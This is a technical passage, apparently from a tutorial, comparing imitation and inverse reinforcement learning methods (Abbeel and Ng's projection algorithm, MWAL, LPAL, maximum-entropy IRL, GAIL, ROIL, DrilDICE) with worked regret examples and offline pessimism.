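Write μ̂ for the estimate and μ(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π. The designer then looks for the policy that solves

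min over π, max over w, of w·(μ̂ − μ(π)),

where w ranges over the allowed reward weights. Doko and colleagues describe this as the scheme behind most IRL algorithms. The inner maximum is easy, because for weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 it is just the largest feature gap. The outer minimum is harder. A task with 100 states and 5 actions has about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies, and the objective isn't convex in the action probabilities, so a local search can get stuck. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid this difficulty.

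### Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng build up a mixture of a few policies instead of searching all policies at once. Their algorithm keeps a current point μ̄ in the space of feature expectations and moves it towards μ̂.

1. Pick any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the reward weights to w = μ̂ − μ̄. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Compute the optimal policy for the reward w·features, and its feature expectations.
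4. Draw the line from μ̄ to this new point, move μ̄ to the place on the line closest to μ̂, and return to step 2.

Suppose the van's demonstrator takes the bypass on 70% of trips and the high street on the rest, so that μ̂ = (0.42, 0.3) for speed and pedestrians. If the algorithm starts from the policy that always takes the high street, μ̄ is (0, 1) and the weights are (0.42, −0.7), which reward speed and penalise pedestrians. The best policy for these weights always takes the bypass, which gives (0.6, 0). The line between (0, 1) and (0.6, 0) passes through μ̂, so the algorithm stops with a mixture of 70% bypass and 30% high street.

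Each round makes progress because the new policy is optimal for w, so it scores at least as well under w as the demonstrator does. The line towards it therefore leads closer to μ̂. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most proportional to

k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)),

where k is the number of features. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the first factor alone is 640,000. In practice the algorithm needs far fewer, and they stopped after 30 rounds in their driving simulator.

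To run the mixture, the program picks one policy at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. If it picked again at every step, a mixture of "keep left" and "keep right" would weave across the road. A designer who dislikes the randomness can inspect the policies and choose one. For every reward in the class, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the demonstrator, and the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies. But the right choice depends on the unknown reward, so the guarantee then relies on the designer's judgement.

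### Learning as a game against the reward

Syed and Schapire treat the same problem as a two-player zero-sum game. One player picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the reward weights that make it look worst against the demonstrator. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer must have defined each feature so that more of it is good. The value of the game is

v* = max over policies, min over weights, of w·(μ(π) − μ_E),

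where μ_E is the demonstrator's true feature expectations and the policies include mixtures. Their algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), plays the game over T rounds.

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the current weights.
3. Compare its feature expectations with the demonstrator's. Shrink the weight of each feature by a factor that is smaller the better the policy did on it, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Features on which the policy did badly now count for more.
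4. After T rounds, return a mixture that gives each round's policy probability 1/T.

MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, while the older bound for the projection algorithm grows with k log k. Increasing k from 64 to 1,024 features multiplies MWAL's bound by about 1.7 and the projection algorithm's by more than 16.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, regret relative to the demonstrator is at most ε − v*, where ε must cover errors from planning, evaluating policies and cutting trips short. The planning error is counted only once, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

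The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the players can move in either order without changing the value, so

v* = min over weights of (best possible return − demonstrator's return).

v* is the demonstrator's smallest shortfall from optimal over all rewards in the class, so an improvement is guaranteed only if the demonstrator is suboptimal for every reward in the class. For the van whose demonstrator always takes the high street, v* is the guaranteed gain of 0.6 worked out earlier. If a demonstrator is the best possible on even one feature, v* is zero, because the opponent can put all the weight on that feature.

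If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* is zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

In a driving simulator, one demonstrator drove at top speed and hit 1.1 cars per second, and the projection algorithm learned to do exactly the same. MWAL also drove at top speed but had 0.5 collisions per second. No policy could beat this demonstrator on speed, so v* was zero, and MWAL's improvement was more than the theorem guarantees. From a demonstrator who drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road, MWAL learned to drive at medium speed with no collisions. It reached the same speed and safety record without any demonstrations, which suggests that the policy came mainly from the signs of the features rather than from the demonstrator.

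### A single linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replace the rounds of the game with one calculation. They search over occupancy measures instead of policies. Write x(s,a) for the entries of an occupancy measure. A set of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s,a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ × (expected arrivals in s),

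where the arrivals are the sum of x(s′,a′)P(s|s′,a′) over all states and actions. These equations are linear in x, and so is the return. Their algorithm, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), has three steps.

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations.
2. Find the x that satisfies the equations above and makes B as large as possible, where B is the smallest amount by which any feature expectation exceeds the estimate.
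3. In each state, take action a with probability x(s,a)/Σ_a′ x(s,a′).

The result is a single policy with the same action probabilities at every visit to a state, which is easier to describe and check than a mixture. Averaging the occupancy measures in another algorithm's mixture and applying step 3 also gives a single policy with the same return as the mixture.

If every estimated feature expectation is within ε of the true value, LPAL's regret is at most 2ε − v*. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL reached 95% of the demonstrator's return in 11 seconds, while the fastest version of MWAL took about 19 minutes. But LPAL has one variable for each state-action pair, so it can't handle continuous states without an approximation.

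LPAL does less well when the demonstrator is poor. Syed and colleagues built a demonstrator that drove as fast as possible and ignored everything else, then scored the learned policies under randomly chosen weights. The demonstrator averaged 8.25, LPAL 8.84 and MWAL 9.83. Since v* is zero here, any policy that matches the demonstrator on speed and isn't worse on collisions or leaving the road solves the linear program, even if a much better policy exists. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties. MWAL may do better because it computes policies for weights that are positive on every feature, so every policy is rewarded for avoiding collisions. The formal guarantees of the two methods don't predict this difference.

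### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and matching gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's features and is otherwise as random as possible. When the dynamics are deterministic, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(w · features of the path),

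so paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a better path is exponentially more likely. The algorithm fits w by gradient ascent on the likelihood of the recorded paths. The gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the learner's, so the weights stop changing when the two match.

When the van's demonstrator takes the bypass on 70% of trips, matching requires 0.6w₁ − w₂ = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The weights (1.41, 0) and (0, −0.85) both satisfy this, so the driver's motive is not identified even though the distribution over paths is unique. If the demonstrator always takes the bypass, no finite weights match exactly, and the fitted weights grow without limit. Penalizing the sum of their absolute values prevents this and amounts to requiring a match only within a tolerance, which is reasonable when the totals come from a limited sample.

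The regret guarantee is the same as Abbeel and Ng's, since it comes entirely from matching features. Unlike their method, this one gives the designer a single stochastic policy and a probability for every path, which is useful for prediction. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. This is a test of prediction and doesn't measure regret.

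When the dynamics are random, the exact distribution is generally intractable, so the 2008 paper approximates it by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Later versions use causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the policy's choices but not of the environment.

### Matching without hand-made features

All the methods so far require the designer to supply a list of features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the class of all possible rewards. They prove that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy and then planning for it gives the same policy as solving

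min over π of (distance between the occupancy measures of π and the demonstrator) − (entropy of π).

The designer's penalty on candidate rewards determines the distance between the learner's visits and the demonstrator's. If the penalty allows only weighted sums of features whose squared weights sum to at most 1, the distance is Abbeel and Ng's Euclidean gap. If it allows only non-negative weights that sum to 1, the distance is the worst loss on any single feature, as in MWAL and LPAL. The inferred reward can be read as setting how much each mismatch counts against the learner, so that the learner's best response is to match the demonstrator.

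With no penalty, the policy must match the estimated occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon point out that this is useless in a large task, because most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings and the policy would have to avoid them all. Their method, GAIL, uses a penalty for which the distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the estimated one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it ranges from 0 when they are identical to log 2 when they don't overlap.

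GAIL needs a simulator but not a formula for the dynamics. It trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and improving the policy a little with a reinforcement learning step.

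A small divergence does bound regret. If the divergence between the normalised occupancy measures is d, then for every reward between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √(2d)/(1−γ).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which relates divergence to the largest difference in the probability of any event. The bound covers rewards that no list of features would express, but guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 at γ = 0.99 requires d to be below 0.00005. That divergence must be measured against the demonstrator's true occupancy measure, which is much harder to estimate than a few feature totals. With neural networks, the alternating updates also may not find the minimum.

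Recent work addresses this last weakness. GAIL and its variants are still the standard approach to imitation without reward recovery, according to *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Classical maximum-entropy IRL improves its objective at every round but has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time. Adversarial training avoids solving that problem but loses the steady improvement. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restores the guarantee of steady improvement using only small, local changes to the policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives formal guarantees for a family of non-adversarial methods that were already stable in practice. Both results concern the optimisation, so neither helps with unrepresentative data, where a more stable optimiser would only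 fit the wrong estimate more reliably.

| Method | Rewards covered | Regret if the estimate is exact | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection algorithm | Weighted features, squared weights summing to at most 1 | At most ε | A planning problem per round; returns a mixture |
| MWAL | Weighted features, weights non-negative and summing to 1 | At most ε − v* | A planning problem per round, but far fewer rounds; returns a mixture |
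| LPAL | As for MWAL | At most −v* | One linear program with a variable for every state-action pair |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Weighted features | Zero at an exact match | A planning pass per gradient step; approximate if the dynamics are random |
| GAIL | In principle, every bounded reward | At most √(2d)/(1−γ), if training reaches a divergence of d | Many simulated trips; training can be unstable |

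### Correct actions and a bad policy

All these guarantees depend on the estimate, and a two-state task, simplified from a construction by Doko and colleagues, shows how badly they can fail without it. The learner starts in state A, where it can stay or leave. Leaving leads to state B, which has one action and no way out. The demonstrator always stays, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its occupancy measure for (A stay, A leave, B) is (10, 0, 0).

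Now suppose that the demonstrator provides one example for each state: stay in A, and take the only action in B. These examples fully specify a policy, but a matching method treats them as frequencies. A and B appear equally often, so scaling the counts to total 10 gives an estimate of (5, 0, 5).

No policy has this occupancy measure, because the learner can't reach B without leaving A. If a policy stays in A a discounted s times, the flow equations make its occupancy (s, 1 − 0.1s, 9 − 0.9s). Take one feature for each of the three entries, and allow weights of either sign, as Doko and colleagues do in their version of LPAL. The algorithm then minimises the largest of

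|s − 5|, 1 − 0.1s and |4 − 0.9s|.

The minimum is at s = 5, where the gaps are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. LPAL therefore returns (5, 0.5, 4.5), a policy that leaves A with probability 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, at each step in A. If the true reward is 1 for each step of staying, the demonstrator earns 10 and the learner earns 5, so the regret is 5, half the maximum possible return. The correct policy was available, but its largest gap from the estimate is 5, ten times that of the policy LPAL returned.

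The other distances give almost the same answer. GAIL is shown here without its entropy term.

| | A stay | A leave | B | Chance of leaving A | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| LPAL, weights of either sign | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.1% | 5 |
| LPAL and MWAL, non-negative weights | 4.74 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 10% | 5.3 |
| Abbeel and Ng's Euclidean gap | 4.78 | 0.52 | 4.70 | 9.8% | 5.2 |
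| GAIL | 5.11 | 0.49 | 4.40 | 8.7% | 4.9 |

Behaviour cloning has zero regret here because it copies "stay" in A and never reaches B. ROIL, which also uses the recorded actions without their frequencies, recovers the demonstrator's policy too.

More data of the same kind would not reduce the error of 5. A thousand examples for each state would still split equally between A and B, so the estimate would still be (5, 0, 5) and LPAL would solve the same problem. Extra data reduce only random error, and this error comes entirely from the choice of states. Recording complete trips from the start would fix it, because every recorded step would then be "stay in A".

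Doko and colleagues found the same pattern in a 40 × 40 grid world. With up to 10,000 samples from the demonstrator's own trips, LPAL did very well and improved with more samples. They then used a random policy to choose the states, while the demonstrator supplied the correct action in each. On this data, LPAL and the other matching methods did poorly, and more samples didn't reliably help.

The smallest gap the optimiser can achieve sometimes reveals a problem with the inputs. If the estimate were exact, the demonstrator's own policy would match it, so this gap would be zero. In the example it is 0.5 for LPAL and 0.64 in Euclidean distance, so the projection algorithm would never reach a tolerance below 0.64. A gap much larger than sampling error could explain means that the data, the dynamics or the assumed start states are wrong. A small gap does not rule out such errors. Suppose that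 the van's demonstrator takes the bypass on 90% of trips, but the company archives every high-street trip and only one bypass trip in nine. The archive then contains equal numbers of each, and a policy that matches this split perfectly has a worst-case regret of 0.4.

But when the visit frequencies are representative, ignoring them wastes information. Suppose the van's recorder switches on only after the junction, and every recording shows the van on the bypass. Behaviour cloning has no example of what to do at the junction. A matching method can infer that the van must have turned onto the bypass, because no other turn leads there.

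## Minimising worst-case regret over every demonstrator consistent with the data

A designer can infer the van's turn from recordings made further down the road only if those recordings are representative. If the company kept the bypass recordings and deleted the others, the inference is wrong. The basic form of ROIL (Robust Offline Imitation Learning), the method of Doko and colleagues, does not use how often records occur. It uses each record only as evidence of which action the demonstrator takes in one state. Any policy that agrees with all the records could be the demonstrator's, and ROIL searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against all such policies.

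Minimising worst-case regret is an older idea. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used it to plan when a user had only partly specified the reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gave a linear program for regret relative to the demonstrator under a sample of plausible rewards. That program needs the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which, as the paper notes, a handful of demonstrations can't determine accurately. ROIL replaces the estimate of that measure with a set of possible demonstrators.

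### From recorded actions to a linear program

Write Π(D) for the policies that always take the recorded action in every recorded state. They may do anything in the other states. ROIL solves

min over π, max over π_E, max over r, of (return of π_E − return of π),

where π and the possible demonstrator π_E both range over Π(D), and r ranges over weighted sums of features with absolute weights that sum to at most 1. The basic version assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic but not that it is optimal. The problem looks hard, because the maximum involves an unknown policy and an unknown reward multiplied together. Doko and colleagues reduce it to a linear program in six steps.

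1. Search over occupancy measures, using the same flow equations as LPAL. In each recorded state, set the occupancy of every unrecorded action to zero. The occupancy measures that remain, written Υ, are exactly those of the policies in Π(D).
2. Rewrite the regret as w·(μ(v) − μ(u)), where u is the learner's occupancy measure, v is the demonstrator's, and μ gives their feature expectations.
3. Keep only the corners of the weight set. For a fixed u, the worst-case regret is the largest of many linear functions of w, so it is convex in w, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Each corner puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature, so k features give 2k corners.
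4. For each corner w, compute b(w), the highest return that any consistent policy can earn under w. This is ordinary planning with the excluded actions deleted.
5. Find the u in Υ that gives the smallest t, subject to t ≥ b(w) − w·μ(u) at every corner.
6. Convert u into a policy by dividing each action's occupancy by the total for its state.

In the van example, when no recording covers the junction, the recordings from the roads exclude nothing because each road has only one action. The van may therefore take the bypass with any probability p, which gives feature expectations of 0.6p for speed and 1 − p for pedestrians.

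| Weights (speed, pedestrians) | Highest return of a consistent policy | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | t ≥ 0.6 − 0.6p |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | t ≥ 0.6p |
| (0, 1) | 1 | t ≥ p |
| (0, −1) | 0 | t ≥ 1 − p |

The smallest possible t is 0.5, at p = 0.5, so ROIL tosses a coin at the junction. If a single recording showed the van turning onto the bypass there, p would have to be 1 and t would fall to 0.

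The optimal t is an upper bound on regret, whichever consistent policy is the demonstrator's and whichever reward in the class is true. The bound holds however the recorded states were chosen and needs no estimate of the demonstrator's visits. It assumes correct dynamics, adequate features and correctly recorded actions. The flow equations include the start distribution, so a designer can use the one the learner will meet in deployment.

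Step 6 divides by a total that is zero in states the learner never reaches. Doko and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a trip can start in any state. Without this assumption, the designer has to assign an action to each of those states, and the recorded action is the natural choice where one exists.

### The centre of the smallest box

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, and the consistent policies form a polytope. ROIL's worst-case regret is the distance from the learner's point to the farthest consistent point, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. Minimising it means finding the smallest box with equal sides that contains the polytope and choosing its centre, called a Chebyshev centre. For the van, the consistent policies lie on the line from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0). The smallest box has sides of length 1, and ROIL chooses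 (0.3, 0.5).

The optimal t is at least half the widest range of any feature, since no point can be closer than that to both ends of the range. It can be larger, because the centre of the box may not correspond to any consistent policy. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) notes, for a related problem, that the Chebyshev centre of a set can lie outside the set even when the set is convex. For example, suppose the demonstrator may take any of four routes. Three each collect one unit of a different feature, and the fourth collects nothing. The centre of the box has half a unit of every feature, but no mixture of the routes can reach it, because a mixture's three totals sum to at most 1. The best mixture collects a third of a unit of each feature, so t is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

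The linear program requires the learner to follow the recorded actions. The paper's geometric formula lets the learner use any policy, which can give a lower t. Suppose a fifth route collects half a unit of each feature, but the recordings show the demonstrator never takes it. Taking that route would still limit the learner's regret to 1/2. A designer who cares only about the guarantee could therefore let the learner depart from the recorded actions while still requiring the possible demonstrators to follow them.

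The cap on the weights keeps the problem tractable. If each weight could separately be as large as 1, there would be 2^k corners, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 64 features. If the squares of the weights had to sum to at most 1, the weight set would be a ball, which has no finite list of corners. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* cites a proof that the underlying problem, finding the largest distance between two points in a polytope described by inequalities, is NP-hard for all the usual distances except the largest coordinate difference. The problem becomes easy given a list of the polytope's corners, but with 20 unrecorded states and 5 actions in each, there are up to 10¹⁴ deterministic consistent policies, and each may be a corner.

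A designer who prefers the cap on squared weights can still use ROIL's result. With k features, the Euclidean length of a gap vector is at most √k times its largest entry, so regret is at most √k × t. For 64 features, this multiplies the bound by 8.

### Exact recovery when every state has a demonstration

If the records cover every state and the demonstrator is deterministic, only one policy is consistent with them. ROIL must return that policy, and t is 0. In the two-state task where LPAL had a regret of 5, the record at A excludes leaving. The occupancy of staying then has to satisfy x = 1 + 0.9x, which gives x = 10 and no visits to B. ROIL therefore copies the demonstrator exactly. (Anyone reusing the paper's own version of this task should rederive its occupancies, because the printed formula for the demonstrator becomes negative when the transition probability ε is below 1 − γ.)

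Exact recovery is not a strong result by itself, since a lookup table of recorded actions would also achieve it. ROIL is more useful when some states have no record, because it can determine whether the gaps matter. In the two-state task, the record at B was unnecessary because no policy consistent with the record at A ever reaches B. If t is large, the constraints that hold with equality show which features are still uncertain. For the van, these are the two pedestrian constraints. The designer can then ask for demonstrations in unrecorded states where the choice of action affects those features.

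### A missing start state

Doko and colleagues also give a task in which ROIL fails. The learner starts in state 1, where one action leads to state 2 and the other to state 3, and it stays forever in whichever state it reaches. Each step in state 2 earns 1 and each step in state 3 earns −1. The demonstrator goes to state 2, but every record comes from state 2, so the data don't show which action it took in state 1.

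With a discount factor of 0.9, going to state 2 earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and going to state 3 earns −9. The reward is a single feature, and the designer doesn't know its sign. Policies consistent with the data can have any total between −9 and 9, so ROIL chooses the middle and takes each action half the time. It earns 0 and the demonstrator earns 9, so its regret is 9. More records from state 2 would not help. The designer can see the problem from the linear program, whose optimal t is 9. Mixing the actions is reasonable given what ROIL assumes, because a learner that committed to one action could have a regret of 18.

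LPAL can do well here, because the many records from state 2 suggest that the demonstrator chose to go there. Doko and colleagues therefore offer a version of ROIL for data that are nearly on-policy. It keeps only the consistent policies whose feature expectations are all within ε of the estimate from the data. In this task, scaling the records to the usual total of 10 gives an estimate of 10 for the feature. The demonstrator's true value is 9, because the first step earns nothing. With ε = 3, the remaining policies have totals between 7 and 9. ROIL chooses a policy with a total of 8, which goes to state 2 with probability 17/18, and its regret falls to 1.

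Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the regret of this version. As long as at least one consistent policy is within ε of the estimate,

regret ≤ (largest error in the estimated feature expectations) + ε.

In the example, the bound is 1 + 3 = 4, while the actual regret is 1. If ε equals the estimation error, the bound is twice that error, which matches LPAL's bound. So the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when the estimate is good. It doesn't establish that ROIL is robust to off-policy data.

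In the two-state task, for example, the demonstrator's policy is the only consistent one, and its largest gap from the misleading estimate is 5. Setting ε to 5 gives a bound of 10, which is the most any policy could lose in that task, but ROIL's regret is 0. For off-policy data, the appropriate guarantee is the optimal t of the basic program, which is also 0.

The designer doesn't know the estimation error, so Doko and colleagues suggest setting ε to a multiple of the smallest gap that any policy can achieve. This rule can leave the program with no solution. In the two-state task, the smallest gap over all policies is 0.5, so the demonstrator's policy qualifies only if the multiplier is at least 10. Using the smallest gap over consistent policies instead avoids the problem. If that gap is much larger than the smallest gap over all policies, the recorded frequencies are probably not the demonstrator's.

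### Discarding rewards and testing on a grid

Assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal also makes ROIL less cautious. The variant ROIL-P discards rewards under which the demonstrator's estimated return is more than τ below the best possible return. In the three-state task, the demonstrator is in state 2 in the recorded data. A small τ therefore rules out all but the smallest negative weights, and ROIL-P goes to state 2 with a probability close to 1.

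ROIL-P has two weaknesses as a source of guarantees. The first is that it also depends on the estimated visits, so it can discard the true reward. In the two-state task, the true reward is 1 for each stay in A. Under that reward, the estimated visits give a return of 5 and the best possible return is 10, a shortfall of 5. Under a wrong reward of 1 for each step in B, the shortfall is only 4. With τ = 4, ROIL-P would keep the wrong reward and discard the true one. This does no harm in the two-state task, because only one policy is consistent with the records, but it could when more than one policy is consistent.

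The other weakness is in Doko and colleagues' implementation, which samples weights at random and sets τ so that 10% of the samples pass. The resulting t covers mixtures of those samples but not other rewards that pass the same test. The 10% is also a quota that doesn't measure how good the demonstrator is.

Doko and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 40 × 40 grid world where LPAL did poorly with off-policy data. Moves were noisy, and each square's colour determined its features. They drew the reward weights at random and used a demonstrator that was optimal for the resulting reward. Averaged over 10 random seeds, ROIL performed well on both on-policy and off-policy data. With few samples, basic ROIL was quite conservative, and ROIL-P improved on it significantly.

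These results support the theory, but the setting favours ROIL. ROIL had the correct transition probabilities, and the demonstrator was optimal, which suited ROIL-P. The cloning baseline acted at random in every unrecorded state, so it couldn't generalise from similar squares as a trained network might. The results for small datasets are more informative, because larger datasets cover more of the grid and leave less for any method to infer. The largest have 10,000 samples for 1,600 squares, or about six per square on average.

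### Randomised demonstrators and larger problems

ROIL's consistency rule doesn't suit a demonstrator whose choices vary in the same state. If the van takes the bypass on 70% of trips, the recordings show both turns at the junction, and no policy can take both with probability 1. The linear program excludes only unrecorded actions, so it would allow any mixture of the two turns, not just those close to 70%. It would also exclude a rare action that is missing from the recordings by chance.

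Doko and colleagues suggest a looser rule for this case, which requires the share of each action in each state to be within ε of its share in the records. Multiplying through by the state's total occupancy makes this a linear constraint, so the program is no harder to solve. For the van, ε = 0.1 allows bypass probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. ROIL chooses 0.7, and its worst-case regret is 0.1. Doko and colleagues use the same ε for every state, but a state with a single record always gives shares of 0 and 1, however random the demonstrator is. A designer should therefore use a larger ε in states with few records.

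The method also applies only to small, finite problems with known dynamics. The linear program has a variable for every state-action pair, which comes to 6,400 for the grid world. A record constrains only the exact state in which the demonstrator acted, so a driver's action at one speed gives no information about what to do at a slightly higher speed. Doko and colleagues leave continuous states and actions to future work.

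### Reweighting behaviour cloning

When there are too many states for a linear program, or the dynamics are unknown, a designer can instead reweight the data used in behaviour cloning. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this, called DrilDICE, which doesn't infer a reward. It assumes that every recorded action is what a deterministic demonstrator would do, but allows the recorded states to come from any distribution. Each record must include the next state. DrilDICE doesn't address noisy actions or changed dynamics. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robust method for changed dynamics.

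Seo and colleagues show why a low cloning error isn't enough on such data. The policy that makes the T²ε bound tight always makes an irreversible error at the first of 100 steps, so its regret is 100. If first steps make up 0.1% of the dataset instead of 1%, the measured error rate ε falls from 1% to 0.1% and T²ε falls from 100 to 10, but the regret is still 100.

DrilDICE trains the policy for a bad case instead of for the average record:

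min over π, max over d, of (average copying error of π under d) − α × (divergence of d from the data).

Here d is a distribution over states and actions, and α controls how far it can differ from the data. Without further restriction, d could put all its weight on the state where the policy does worst. The method therefore requires d to satisfy the flow equations, so that some policy could produce it.

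The algorithm has three main steps.

1. Train a policy by ordinary cloning and measure its copying error C(s) at each recorded state.
2. Fit a function ν(s) that enforces the flow equations. Compute e = C(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s) for each record, where s′ is the next state, and give greater weight to records with a larger e. No weight may be negative.
3. Train the policy again with these weights. In the continuous-control tasks, the algorithm alternates between updating ν and the policy.

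If the flow equations were enforced exactly, their only solution d would be the demonstrator's own visit frequencies, because the weights apply only to recorded pairs, all of which contain the demonstrator's action. In the two-state task, the normalised equations are d(A) = 0.1 + 0.9d(A) and d(B) = 0.9d(B), which give d(A) = 1 and d(B) = 0. Since each state makes up half the data, the record at A gets a weight of 2 and the record at B a weight of 0. Reweighting thus recovers the right frequencies even though those in the data are wrong. In practice, approximate models enforce the equations only roughly, which leaves the maximisation some choice of d.

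This correction requires records from every state the demonstrator visits. In the three-state task, no record comes from the start state, so no set of weights can satisfy the flow equations. Even when the distributions considered include the demonstrator's, regret is only guaranteed to be at most T² times the worst copying error. Restricting d to distributions that satisfy the flow equations tightens this bound, but the bound still grows quadratically with the horizon for a given error.

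Seo and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four rooms and on simulated walking and running robots. They distorted each dataset by over-representing some rooms, actions, groups of states or times within a trip. Comparing DrilDICE with two of the other methods helps to show which of its parts matter. DR-BC is also trained for a bad distribution near the data but omits the flow equations. OptiDICE-BC keeps the flow equations but uses the distribution with the lowest copying error instead of the highest. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

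| Dataset | Cloning | DR-BC | OptiDICE-BC | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, room 3 over-represented | 88.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Same, worst quarter of episodes | 55.3 | 55.9 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Walker, two groups of actions in equal shares | 32.3 | 30.5 | 6.4 | 72.1 |
| Half-cheetah, late steps over-represented | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

In the four-room task, room 3 made up 8.9% of the original data and 40% of the distorted data. Cloning learned the right action in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. Both methods that use the flow equations improved on cloning by a similar amount, so the equations seem to account for most of the gain. In the walking task, by contrast, preparing for the worst distribution helped greatly and preparing for the best made performance worse. This fits the idea that the choice of d can matter more when the approximations are rougher.

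In the printed results, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 robot settings with rebalanced states or actions, though the paper's text gives 14 of 15. It also led in 11 of the 12 settings that over-represented particular times. But its performance depends on how it measures divergence. For the walker in the table, replacing the smoothed total variation distance with a smoothed χ² divergence lowered its score from 72.1 to 47.9. Coverage was also better than the distortions suggest, because the researchers added an example from every state to the grid data and a complete trajectory to each robot dataset. Even so, every method nearly failed on the half-cheetah when most records came from late in the trajectory.

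Seo and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between copying error and return. A copying loss treats a steering error the same on an empty road as beside a pedestrian, unless the designer builds the difference into the loss. ROIL's objective distinguishes such errors because a wrong action raises its regret only by changing the feature expectations. However, the designer must know the features and the dynamics.

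## Learning from logged data when the dynamics are unknown

ROIL can account for the consequences of a wrong action because the designer supplies the dynamics, but many designers have only logs. These usually contain a few demonstrations and a larger set of transitions, which are easier to collect and each record a state, an action and the next state. One approach is to fit a model of the dynamics to the transitions, then infer a reward and compute a policy inside the model. But the planner picks whichever policy does best in the model, so it favours policies that the model's errors make look better than they are. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this model exploitation and warns that such policies can do far worse in reality than the model predicted.

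### A 5% error that changes the ranking

Suppose the van must choose between the bypass and a farm track. Each step on the bypass earns 0.8. Each step on the track earns 1, but after every step there is a 5% chance that the van gets stuck in mud and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return from the first step on the road is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the bypass and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9 for the track, so the demonstrator takes the bypass.

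The logs contain 5,000 steps on the bypass and 10 on the track. There is a 60% chance that none of those 10 steps ended in mud. If none did, the model's estimated probability of getting stuck is 0 instead of the true 0.05, which raises the track's estimated return to 10. A planner that uses this model takes the track and has a regret of 1.1.

The error is small but recurs at every step. *WOMBET* (2026) defines a model's one-step bias as the expected true value of the next state under the model minus its expected true value under the real dynamics. On the track, this bias is 0.05 × 6.9 ≈ 0.34. It recurs over the van's 10 discounted steps, and each occurrence is multiplied by 0.9 because it affects value one step later. The total is 0.9 × 10 × 0.34 ≈ 3.1, which is the full gap between 10 and 6.9.

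The same error, 5% in one probability, also reverses the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose the reward is w times the earnings above, with w between −1 and 1. In the model, the demonstrator's choice is optimal only if 8w ≥ 10w, so w can't be positive. Under the real dynamics, it is optimal only if 8w ≥ 6.9w, so w can't be negative.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimism lowers the estimated value of states and actions on which data are scarce. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the planner replaces the reward r(s,a) with

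r(s,a) − λu(s,a).

Here u bounds the error in the model's transition probabilities, and λ converts that error into return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of a state lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so λ = γ/(1−γ) is large enough. For the van, λ = 9. An error bound of 0.05 on the track gives a penalty of 0.45 per step and a penalised return of 5.5, so the bypass again ranks above the track.

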